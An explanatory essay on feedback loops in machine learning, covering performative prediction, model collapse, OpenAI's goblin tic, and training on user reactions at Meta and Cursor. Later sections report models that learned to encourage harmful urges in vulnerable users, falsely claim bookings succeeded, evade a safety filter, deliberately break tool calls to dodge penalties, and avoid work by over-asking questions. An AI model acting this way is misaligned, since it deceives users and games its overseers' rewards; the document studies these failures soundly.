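In the urn model, patrols changed what the police recorded but not the amount of crime. Some predictions, however, change the outcome itself. A bank that considers an applicant a poor risk may charge a high interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions performative and study what happens when developers keep retraining on the resulting data.

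In one of their examples, a model predicts a single number, and the outcome equals 1 plus ε times the prediction. Retraining sets the next prediction equal to the latest outcome:

$$\text{next} = 1 + \varepsilon \times \text{current}$$

The number ε measures how strongly the prediction influences the outcome. If ε is 0.5 and the first prediction is 0, the next four are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and later ones approach 2. If ε is 1.2, the next four are 1, 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and the predictions grow without limit.

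A prediction that retraining leaves unchanged is performatively stable. In this example the stable value is $1/(1-\varepsilon)$. When $\varepsilon = 1.2$, a stable value still exists (−5), but each retraining moves the model's prediction further from it.

For models with many parameters, Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{L}$$

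Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. $\gamma$ measures how sharply the training loss curves around its minimum, and $L$ limits how quickly its slope can change. Each retraining cuts the distance to the stable point to at most $\varepsilon L/\gamma$ times its previous value. The proof requires a loss with a single, clearly curved minimum, which the training loss of a large neural network does not have.

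Retraining can also make predictions oscillate. Suppose drivers avoid a road when an app predicts a jam there, so that the outcome is 0 (no jam) if the prediction is at least one half and 1 (a jam) otherwise. The retrained model then alternates between predicting 0 and 1 and is always wrong. A constant prediction of one half would have a smaller average squared error.

A stable model does not always have the lowest possible error. In another example from the same paper, a model predicts the flip of a biased coin whose bias partly depends on the prediction. With a natural bias of 10 percentage points and ε at 0.3, retraining settles on a 64 percent chance of heads for one kind of coin, which matches how often heads then comes up. A prediction of 75 percent has the lowest error. It is overconfident, since heads then comes up only 67.5 percent of the time, but it makes the coin more predictable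 and so reduces the average squared error from 0.230 to 0.225.

Neither figure measures whether anyone benefits from the outcome. A bank can reach a stable point at which it accurately predicts defaults that its own interest rates helped to cause. Its model would pass an accuracy test on fresh data because it fits the world it has changed. Theoretical work such as *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) has greatly widened the range of problems in which developers can find a stable point, but it does not establish whether that point is desirable.

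### Recovering a signal that does not depend on the model

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a more hopeful analysis of strong influence. Hardt assumes that the outcome has some component that the model cannot change, such as the quality of a video, and adds a penalty δ on large predictions. The rule becomes

$$\text{next} = \frac{1 + \varepsilon \times \text{current}}{1 + \delta}$$

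With ε at 1.2 and δ at 1, the predictions now settle at 1.25 instead of growing. This is below the actual outcome of 2.5, but if the influence is the same for every video, the predictions still rank the videos by quality. In Hardt's illustration, a click depends 90 percent on where a platform displays an item and 10 percent on the item's quality, and repeated training still eventually follows quality.

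The conclusion depends on conditions that a real product may not meet. Every item must keep some chance of being seen, and this fails when a system always shows the top-ranked item. The proof for videos also assumes unlimited data. If influence varies between items, the order can change. For example, a video with a quality of 1.0 and an influence of 0.5 settles at a predicted value of 2.0, above a better video with a quality of 1.2 and an influence of 0.2, which settles at 1.5.

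Hardt also shows how a developer could use three successive models to measure the influence. In the example with ε at 0.5 and no penalty, the predictions rise by 1, then 0.5, then 0.25. Each change is ε times the previous one, so the developer can calculate the stable point without waiting for retraining to reach it. The method stops working if the outside world or the strength of the influence changes in the meantime.

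### Medical models retrained on patients they helped

A hospital model that helps doctors prevent deaths can bias the data used to train its successor. Suppose that 40 out of 100 patients with certain symptoms would die without extra treatment. A model flags patients with these symptoms, doctors act on three quarters of the warnings, and treatment halves the deaths among those who receive it. The records then show 25 deaths instead of 40. A model retrained on these records underestimates the risk of death without extra treatment.

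Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, simulated this problem using 130,000 intensive care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. They varied how often doctors followed the model's advice and how well the treatment worked. They set each model's threshold so that it flagged 90 percent of the patients who died, then measured its specificity, the share of survivors it did not flag.

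| Simulated situation | Effect |
|---|---|
| Hospital retrains a mortality model once, after using it | Specificity falls by 9 to 39 percent |
| Hospital builds a mortality model after using one for acute kidney injury | Specificity falls by 8 to 15 percent |
| Hospital uses both models at the same time | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28 percent |

Lower specificity means more false alarms. The second situation matters most for planning because the mortality model did not cause the problem. Patients who avoided kidney injury because of the first model may also have avoided death, so any later model of a related outcome is trained on altered records.

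These figures come from a simulation, and their ranges are wide because they depend on doctors' behaviour and treatment, which hospitals rarely know in advance. Vaid and colleagues tested only yes-or-no predictions from tables of patient data, and found no updating method that worked in every situation.

Random exploration would mean withholding treatment from some patients predicted to be at risk, which doctors could seldom justify. In the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, Vaid recommends that hospitals track every patient whose care a prediction has affected. A developer could then exclude those patients from the training data or model the effect of treatment explicitly. The drawback of excluding them is that the remaining patients would mostly be those predicted to be at low risk.

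Chat assistants can also change outcomes, for example when raters come to expect the style of the AI text they read. Their developers have an advantage over a hospital because showing a rater an unfamiliar style does no harm.

### How "goblin" spread through OpenAI's models

A model's outputs can also become training data directly. The best-documented habit that may have spread this way is ChatGPT's harmless tendency to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why this began.

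The company first noticed the pattern in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and staff were checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked them to include it. They found a clear rise in its use but were not alarmed.

The habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found it concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI had instructed the model to act as an enthusiastic, playful mentor under this personality, and used a separate reward to encourage the style during reinforcement learning. Staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare responses to the same tasks with and without the creature words, and found that this reward tended to give higher scores to responses that contained them.

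Its effect spread beyond the personality OpenAI had designed it for. As creature words became more common during training with the Nerdy instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses produced without those instructions. OpenAI proposes a loop to explain how the habit then grew. In this loop, training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded responses contain the habit. The model then repeats it more often, its responses are added to the data for supervised fine-tuning, and the next round of training makes the habit even more likely.

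The company measured several parts of this explanation and inferred others:

| Part of the explanation | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The habit grew after GPT-5.1 | "Goblin" rose by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent in ChatGPT | Measured |
| It was concentrated in one personality | Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of "goblin" mentions | Measured |
| The Nerdy reward favoured creature words | Responses with them scored higher in 76.2 percent of audited datasets | Measured |
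| The habit grew outside the Nerdy setting | Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions | Measured |
| Nerdy training caused that wider growth | The two rates rose together | Inferred |
| Creature words entered later training data | A search found many examples in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data | Observed; no count given |
| Reusing responses strengthened the habit | It fits the order of events | Inferred |

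Per response, the Nerdy personality mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT. With a gap that large, the word's general popularity on the internet is an unlikely cause. The reward comparison provides a plausible one.

The evidence for the role of reused responses is weaker. The same model answers with and without the Nerdy instructions, so a reward applied in one setting can change its behaviour in the other without any reuse of data. Reuse could explain how the habit passed to a new model, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and its training may also have included the faulty reward. OpenAI reports no comparison of models trained with and without the reused responses, which would test this directly.

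OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4's responses. The company also removed the reward that favoured these words and filtered training data that contained them. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy setting but mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, forbids the model from mentioning goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant.

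Filtering worked on words that staff could name, though they still had to judge which words were tics. The search turned up trolls, ogres, raccoons and pigeons as further tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A habit of tone or reasoning would be much harder to filter.

A model may even pass on traits through data that shows no sign of them. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes experiments on this effect, called subliminal learning. A model that preferred owls generated data unrelated to owls. A second model, fine-tuned on this data, also came to prefer owls, even after the researchers had filtered the data. The effect disappeared when the two models came from different base models. Successive versions of a product often share a base model, so checking the content of reused responses may not stop a trait from passing to the next version.

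### What happens when models train on their own text

In the goblin case, a rare word became common, but training on model outputs can also make rare things disappear. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as a process in which generated data pollute the training set of the next generation, which then learns a distorted picture of reality. Early collapse removes rare cases. In late collapse, the outputs barely resemble the original data and often have far less variety.

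Successor models lose rare expressions mainly because of sampling. If an expression appears in one text out of 1,000, a sample of 1,000 texts will miss it 37 percent of the time. A model that learns only from that sample won't learn to produce the expression, so the next sample won't contain it either. In a simple model that copies the frequencies in its data, every loss is permanent, and after enough generations only one kind of output remains. A model that is too simple for its data, or a training method with systematic errors, can make the degradation worse.

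The team tested this by fine-tuning OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They then used the model to generate a replacement for the whole dataset, 64 tokens at a time, and trained the next generation on it. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. The first model had a perplexity of 34. When later generations were trained without any of the original data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. The later models mostly produced text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, and a few passages it would never have produced.

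In a second version, Shumailov and colleagues added a random 10 percent of the original data in every generation, and performance fell only slightly. They also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the longer training may explain part of the difference.

### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that severe model collapse depends on discarding old data. They trained small language models (9 to 125 million parameters) on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size. When the new collection replaced the previous one, the next model made more errors on test data. When they added it to everything collected so far, errors stayed level or fell.

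A growing collection also gives later models more text to learn from, so the team ran a control in which each new collection was entirely synthetic but as large as the accumulated one. Performance still declined, though more slowly. The benefit therefore came from both the original stories and the amount of text.

For simple linear models, the error that each generation adds can be calculated. If each generation's data replace the previous data, every generation adds as much error as the first. If synthetic data accumulate without the original data, generation $i$ adds $1/i$ of that amount. If the original data are also kept, generation $i$ adds at most $1/i^2$ of that amount. The table gives the total error as a multiple of the first model's error.

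| Generations | Replace the data | Replace with a growing synthetic set | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

The total in the last column never exceeds 1.65, however many generations follow. In practice, models that generate molecules behaved much like the language models, but those that generate faces slowly kept getting worse even when the data accumulated. They still produced the main kinds of variation, such as men and women, but seemed to lose details such as glasses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also used stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written, so their "original" data were not human text.

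### Where the debate stands in 2026

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as collapse. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. In one experiment with images, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One team called this collapse because the error had risen, and another said the models had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising.

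Schaeffer and colleagues consider the most dramatic predictions unrealistic because AI companies do not delete their old data before each training run. Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation study. But the group takes the loss of rare cases seriously and notes that it can harm marginalised groups most. A model can get worse at a dialect that few people write while its average error stays the same.

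Later work supports the view that collapse is avoidable, but under more conditions. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) summarises the research as showing that stability depends on the quality of the first model, the share of real data that developers retain, and how the amount of data changes over time. Even accumulation works only under certain mathematical conditions. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), even without collapse, a model trained on an accumulated mixture of real and synthetic data performs worse than one trained purely on real data.

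Researchers also disagree about how much real data is enough. In Hardt's calculation, a fixed share of each training set is fresh human text and the rest comes from the latest model. If a tenth is fresh, the gap between the model and human text shrinks by 10 percent each round and falls below 1 percent of its original size after 44 rounds. If the developer instead keeps all past outputs and adds new data in the same proportion, the old outputs slow the correction so much that the gap takes roughly a thousand rounds to halve.

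The calculation assumes unlimited data, so it leaves out the sampling error that Shumailov and colleagues identified as the main cause of collapse. With limited data, one tenth fresh data may be too little. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that errors kept accumulating at that share in experiments with diffusion models, a kind of image generator. The two results are consistent if fresh data remove a fixed fraction of the gap in each round while sampling adds new error, because the outcome then depends on which effect is larger.

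Xie and Hu are more pessimistic. They write in their review that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, that larger models are more prone to it, and that researchers generally regard it as irreversible. The first claim is easier to defend if collapse means any loss of performance. The claim that collapse is irreversible applies best to a closed loop, since a developer who has kept the original data can retrain on it.

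Direct tests on language models remain small. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) used GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and left open whether its results hold at larger scale. No published experiment has trained a leading model through many full generations, as doing so would cost far too much.

Most of this debate concerns the first, very large training run on web text. Fine-tuning on a model's own best responses can come closer to the replacement setting, because the datasets are smaller and a developer may build a new one for each version. The Llama 2 version that became worse at rhyming poems after such training is a mild example.

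Human ratings can help when they are used to select which outputs to reuse. *SynthSentry* (2026) reports a proof that retraining on outputs chosen by people makes a model better at satisfying their preferences, provided that the selection is reliable. It adds that the known remedies assume the developer controls the loop, knows which model generated the data, or has labels for the data. Someone collecting text from the web often has none of these, but a company reusing its own model's responses can have all three if it stores the source of every training example, including the model version and the reward used to select it.

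### When a reward keeps adding the same habit

Human text counters model collapse by restoring rare examples to the training set. It is less effective against a behavior that reinforcement learning strengthens again in every round.

Suppose a word appears in 0.1 percent of human answers, and a faulty reward triples its frequency during reinforcement learning. The next model's fine-tuning set is half human answers and half outputs from the finished model. The word's frequency after fine-tuning, in percent, then follows the rule

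$$\text{next} = 0.05 + 1.5 \times \text{current}$$

This is the retraining rule of Perdomo and colleagues with different numbers. Because the multiplier is above 1, the word becomes more common in every generation until it is too frequent for the reward to triple. If human answers make up four fifths of the set, the rule becomes 0.08 + 0.6 × current. The word then settles at 0.2 percent after fine-tuning and 0.6 percent after reinforcement learning, which is still six times its frequency in human answers.

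Removing the faulty reward changes the result more than adding human text does. Without that reward, if half the set is still model outputs, the word's next frequency in percent is 0.05 + 0.5 × its current frequency, so it gradually returns to 0.1 percent. If the set contains no human answers, the word stays about as common as the reward had made it.

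## Training on the reactions of users

OpenAI's staff wrote the reward that spread the goblin habit. A company can also base the reward on how users react to the product. Users press thumbs buttons, add heart emojis, accept or delete suggested code, and complain in their next message. Any of these reactions can determine which responses training makes more likely.

User reactions cost almost nothing to collect and arrive within minutes or hours, while paid ratings come in weekly batches. The reactions concern the version now in service, so the data are on-policy, and they come from the people the product is meant for. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, argue that paid raters who follow a company's guidelines may not want what ordinary users want.

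### What a reaction records

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of users who give explicit feedback at 1 to 3 percent and notes that these users often hold extreme opinions. A user who clicks to approve a response must both like it and take the trouble to show it, and *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) separates these two events. A user who gives no feedback may therefore be either satisfied or unhappy.

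Suppose 60 percent of users like a chatty reply, and 1 percent of those who like it press thumbs-up. Suppose 90 percent like a technical answer, but only 0.2 percent of those who like it press thumbs-up. If each is shown 10,000 times, the chatty reply gets 60 thumbs-up and the technical answer gets 18. A reward model that treats silence as a negative rating will score the chatty reply far higher, although fewer people like it. To correct this, a developer needs to know how readily users react to each kind of reply, and cannot learn that from the clicks alone.

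Users complain in conversations more often than they give praise. In WildFeedback, a dataset of about 89,000 conversations with ChatGPT, GPT-4 labelled 12 percent as showing dissatisfaction and 5 percent as showing satisfaction. Wang and colleagues trained on the complaints by pairing each reply that had annoyed the user with a better reply, which the current model wrote when given the complaint.

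This method had mixed results on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The model's score on WildBench, a test built from real requests, rose from 48.7 to 51.7. Its win rate on AlpacaEval2, another test of chat quality, rose from 37.7 to 46.6 percent. More than half of the AlpacaEval2 gain came from a warm-up on 491 conversations in which a revised reply had satisfied an unhappy user. After correction for answer length, training on the complaints added less than one point to the warm-up's result, so the model may have won more often mainly because it wrote longer answers.

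Users can also react before they know how well a response works, for example by giving a thumbs-up to a travel plan before the trip or to a piece of code before anyone has run it.

### Hearts on Meta AI

Han and colleagues tested training on user reactions in a live product, Meta's AI chatbot. Users can press and hold a reply to add a heart, and about 0.1 percent of replies receive one. The team chose hearts partly because people who gave them tended to come back. A rise of 10 percentage points in a new user's share of hearts was associated with 8 percent higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week, compared with 5 percent for thumbs-up. People who already liked the chatbot may have given more hearts, so this does not show that replies that receive hearts make users stay.

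The team trained a reward model on a million replies, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict whether a reply would get one. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated strongly (0.95) with the change in the real rate of hearts, but the model was poor at telling true statements from false ones. It also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because users seldom give a refusal a heart. Filtering unsafe examples out of the training data barely helped.

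The researchers then trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. All three weighted a reward for helpfulness at 0.7 and a reward for safety at 0.3. The weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
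| Hearts per million replies, approximately | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The smaller increase in hearts is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from under 1 to about 19 percent. The larger one is well established. The researchers report helpfulness losses of 4 and 16 percent, but these percentages mean little because the helpfulness score has no natural zero. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a score gap of 0.25 means that raters would prefer the version trained without hearts in about 56 percent of comparisons.

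The new versions sounded more cheerful, used more exclamation marks, asked about half as many follow-up questions and tended to end the conversation. At the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye for no reason, with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!", and it kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. People often give a heart as they finish a chat, and in the training data messages with "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one, so the model learned to imitate the end of a chat.

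The goodbyes are the most visible symptom, but they explain little of the increase in hearts. At the highest weight, an extra 2.1 percent of replies contained "bye". If each of these had twice the usual chance of a heart, the overall rate would rise by only about 2 percent, but it rose by 28 percent. Most of the increase must have come from other changes, probably the warmer tone, since hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Banning the word would therefore leave nearly all of the increase in place.

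The change also affected every user, though the evidence for it came from very few of them. Per million replies, the most heavily trained version received about 280 more hearts and produced about 20,000 more replies containing "bye". Nobody knows what the 99.9 percent who did not react thought of those replies.

Han and colleagues limited the damage by trying several weights and preferring the moderate one. They also suggest, but did not test, rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply already scores well on helpfulness, so that a goodbye would raise the reward only where it made sense.

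A later Meta team came to trust reactions less. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 successive versions of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict several reactions, including thumbs and whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, and concluded that these predictions were unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning. They give four reasons:

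- Users skip the thumbs button when the model asks a clarifying question and press it after the final answer, so the prediction favours long answers over questions.
- Thumbs-up cluster at the end of conversations, where thanks and flattery are common.
- The share of positive reactions differs between kinds of conversation, so a model can score replies by recognising romantic role-play, for example, without judging their quality.
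- A user's mood from earlier in the conversation affects the prediction for the latest reply.

The team kept two of the predictions, for thumbs-up and for continuing, as extra scores when it ranked sampled replies for fine-tuning. This still selects for reactions, but more weakly. The main reward came from paid annotators, but this did not prevent every failure. The reward model for user traffic preferred version 12 to its predecessor in 70.7 percent of comparisons, well above the usual 50 to 65 percent, yet use per active user fell by 2.9 percent in the live test. The team has since tried to keep that preference rate below 65 percent.

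Nie and colleagues also found that a model can pick up a habit that the reward model doesn't reward. They removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, so emojis could no longer raise the score. Over 120 training steps, the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48. The researchers attribute this to the model copying the style of earlier turns in the conversations used as prompts.

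### Simulated users who reward harm

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what would happen if a model were trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and some users rewarded harmful replies. They used language models to play the users because testing this on real people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful.

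The researchers started with a small Llama 3 model that had already been trained for safety and almost always behaved acceptably. In each round, the latest version talked with the simulated users, who rated the conversations. The researchers then trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations using KTO, a method that learns from single examples marked good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

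| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful urge, such as taking drugs | To encourage the urge |
| Booking a ticket with a faulty tool | Replies that did not mention the error | To claim that the booking had succeeded |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful | The pleasant experience that followed if they tried it | To leave out the risks |
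| Political questions | Agreement with their views | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in larger models from another family, Google's Gemma 2, with up to 27 billion parameters.

At first, every simulated user rewarded the harmful reply. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by letting most users reward good advice. Only 2 percent would reward the chatbot for encouraging their harmful urges, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged these users' urges and gave the others appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility and the two groups differed in some other way.

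The reward explains this result, because only a model that treats the two groups differently gets the highest rating from both. Encouraging everyone would displease 98 percent of users, and encouraging nobody would miss the approval of the other 2 percent. Ordinary personalisation also earns higher ratings by treating users differently, so a training program that uses only the ratings cannot distinguish it from this behaviour.

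Standard tests mostly failed to detect the problem. Scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often stayed about the same after training, and when 2 percent of users were open to manipulation, they matched the original model's. The benchmark prompts contain none of the cues that triggered the harmful replies.

One of the two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was mixing general safety examples into the training data. The model in the therapy setting remained harmful even when these examples made up three quarters of the data, but its benchmark scores improved, so it looked safer than it was.

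The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini filter out harmful conversations before each round of training. This often reduced the harm. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying about the booking and began talking users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This was much harder for the filter to detect. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still learned the behaviour from the borderline ones that passed.

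### What simulated users can establish

Researchers can use a simulation of this kind to see what behavior a given reward produces. If some users reward encouragement and the conversation reveals which users they are, a model trained this way learns to identify them, even if it was safe before training. Researchers can also change one condition at a time, such as the share of vulnerable users, which no company could do with its customers.

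The study cannot show how many real people would give such ratings, because Williams and colleagues wrote that behaviour into the instructions for the simulated users. They also acknowledge that the advice setting is unrealistic. They argue that a small minority is enough, so the simulated users need to resemble only a few real people.

A large service could still learn harmful behavior from its users even if few of them give feedback. If it handles a million conversations a day, users react in 1 percent of them, and 2 percent of those reactions reward harmful encouragement, it collects 200 such reactions a day. Real users' ratings are noisier than those of a language model following instructions, which would slow the learning, but nobody has measured by how much.

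Later evidence from real products supports part of this. OpenAI believes that a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the flattery of its withdrawn GPT-4o update. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that they could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe risks were rare, and the most common, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average.

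The ratings changed when users appeared to have acted on what the model told them. Approval fell below average for conversations that had led to distorted value judgments or actions, but stayed above average for those that had led to distorted beliefs. Users may regret sending a message the AI wrote, but those who still believe a false story have no reason to withdraw a positive rating.

So real users sometimes reward the kind of reply that Williams and colleagues worried about. But Sharma and colleagues did not train a model on these ratings, and their data cannot show that any released model has learned to single out vulnerable people.

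### How Cursor trains its code suggestions

Programmers give a clearer signal than chat users, because they either use the suggested code or don't. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its Tab model on this signal. The model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts with the Tab key. It handles more than 400 million requests a day.

A suggestion that nobody wants is a distraction, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how a reward can teach this. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

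$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive exactly when $p$ is above 25 percent. A suggestion with a 40 percent chance of being accepted earns 0.15 on average, so the model should show it. One with a 10 percent chance loses 0.15, so the model should show nothing. Rewards of $1-t$ for an accepted suggestion and $-t$ for a rejected one would put the threshold at $t$. Staff have to choose that value, and at 25 percent they are treating one accepted suggestion as making up for three rejected ones. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on further edits elsewhere in the file.

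The training method needs on-policy data, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and collect users' reactions to it before the next update. This takes one and a half to two hours.

The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a rate 28 percent higher. These figures imply that accepted suggestions rose by only about 1 percent (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The benefit was fewer interruptions. If users had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79, accept 30 and reject 49 instead of 70.

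Acceptance is also an incomplete measure of a suggestion's quality. Users can't react to suggestions that Tab withholds, and a programmer may accept a suggestion and find a bug in it later.

### A new version every five hours

Composer, Cursor's model for longer tasks, reads files, runs commands and edits code across a whole project. Most of its reinforcement learning takes place in simulated coding sessions, as Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes. Users are much harder to simulate than computers, so Cursor also trains Composer on the live reactions of users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues call this real-time RL in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*.

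Each cycle begins with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version of the model. Software turns the users' behaviour into rewards, which the training program uses to adjust the model. The new version then goes through automated tests, including one that Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions. If the tests show no serious decline, Cursor releases it. A cycle takes about five hours, so a user may use several versions in a day.

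In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, the model's edits remained in the code 2.28 percent more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent. Response times also fell by 10.3 percent, which may explain some of the drop in complaints. Cursor published no sample sizes or margins of error. The figures suggest a modest improvement, and they are based on what people did with the code, which is stronger evidence than a heart reaction.

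The short cycle keeps the data almost entirely on-policy. Jackson and colleagues expect older data to make training harder and increase the risk of overoptimisation. Meta has some evidence that fresh data help. When Nie and colleagues trained a chat model on prompts from conversations with the latest version, use per active user was 10.6 percent higher than with prompts from earlier versions.

### Two loopholes in Composer's reward

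Composer often calls tools, for instance to open a file or run a test. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid calls from the training data. Composer then learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, because discarded examples carried no penalty.

Simple numbers show why this pays. They are illustrative, since Cursor has not published its own. Let a success earn +1 and a failure −1. An honest attempt with a chance $p$ of success is worth

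$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

on average. A discarded example has no effect on training, which amounts to a reward of 0. Deliberate failure is therefore better than an honest attempt whenever $p$ is below 50 percent. On a task with a 30 percent chance of success, trying is worth −0.4 and breaking the call is worth 0.

To remedy this, Cursor counted broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call earns −1, a real attempt has a higher expected reward whenever its probability of success $p$ is above zero, because $2p-1$ is then greater than −1.

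Discarding the failures would also have made the records look better. Suppose a model that makes honest attempts succeeds on 90 percent of 50 easy tasks and 30 percent of 50 hard ones, so it completes 60 of the 100. If it instead breaks its calls on all the hard tasks, it completes only 45, but the 50 examples that remain in the data show a success rate of 90 percent.

The second loophole came from a reward based partly on Composer's edits. Bad edits lowered the reward, but responses without edits carried no penalty, so Composer learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky. Some of these questions were useful, since a programmer's request may be ambiguous. However, nothing in the reward favoured an edit over a further question, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Staff saw the decline in their monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilised the rate.

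In both cases the model could earn 0 by doing nothing. Tab has the same option by design, because the user didn't ask for a suggestion and loses little without one, but a Composer user has asked for the work. One correction would be a small penalty for each question. With a penalty of 0.4 and the same rewards as before, an edit has a higher expected reward than a question once its chance of success exceeds 30 percent, instead of 50. If the penalty is too high, the model will guess when it should ask.

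Cursor has since added more direct checks. For Composer 2, it penalised poor use of tools and tested separately how the model handled ambiguous requests and whether it edited code when it should only have answered a question. In long sessions, a single failed tool call among hundreds barely changes the final reward. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor therefore inserted a short written hint, such as a list of available tools, at the point of the error and trained the model towards what it would have done with that hint.

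### Which tricks would users expose?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more loopholes to exploit, but argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas "real users trying to get things done are less forgiving", so their reactions in effect report each trick as a bug.

Neither of their examples fully supports this. Users probably noticed when a broken tool call left their task undone, but the pipeline discarded that evidence. Staff discovered the excess of questions by watching the rate of edits. Jackson and colleagues also say that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want, but that condition is the point in dispute.

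The argument works best for failures that users see at once and that the reward records. Other harms fit it less well.

| Harm | Would the user notice in time? | Likely reaction |
|---|---|---|
| The code does not run | Yes | A complaint or a deleted edit |
| The model asks needless questions | Yes | Irritation, which a reward based on edits can miss |
| A security flaw that surfaces weeks later | Rarely | Acceptance |
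| A false report that a task is done | Not if the result is hidden | Thanks |
| Agreement with a mistaken belief | Sometimes | Often approval |
| Help with harming someone else | Yes | Approval from the person who asked |

The clearest experimental evidence concerns results that users cannot see. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small Qwen agents every night on the day's conversations with simulated airline and shop customers. A second model judged each conversation by how the customer ended it, and those it judged successful became training examples. The customers could not see the database the agent was changing. One asked the agent to cancel all upcoming flights and thanked it warmly, although it had not completed the task.

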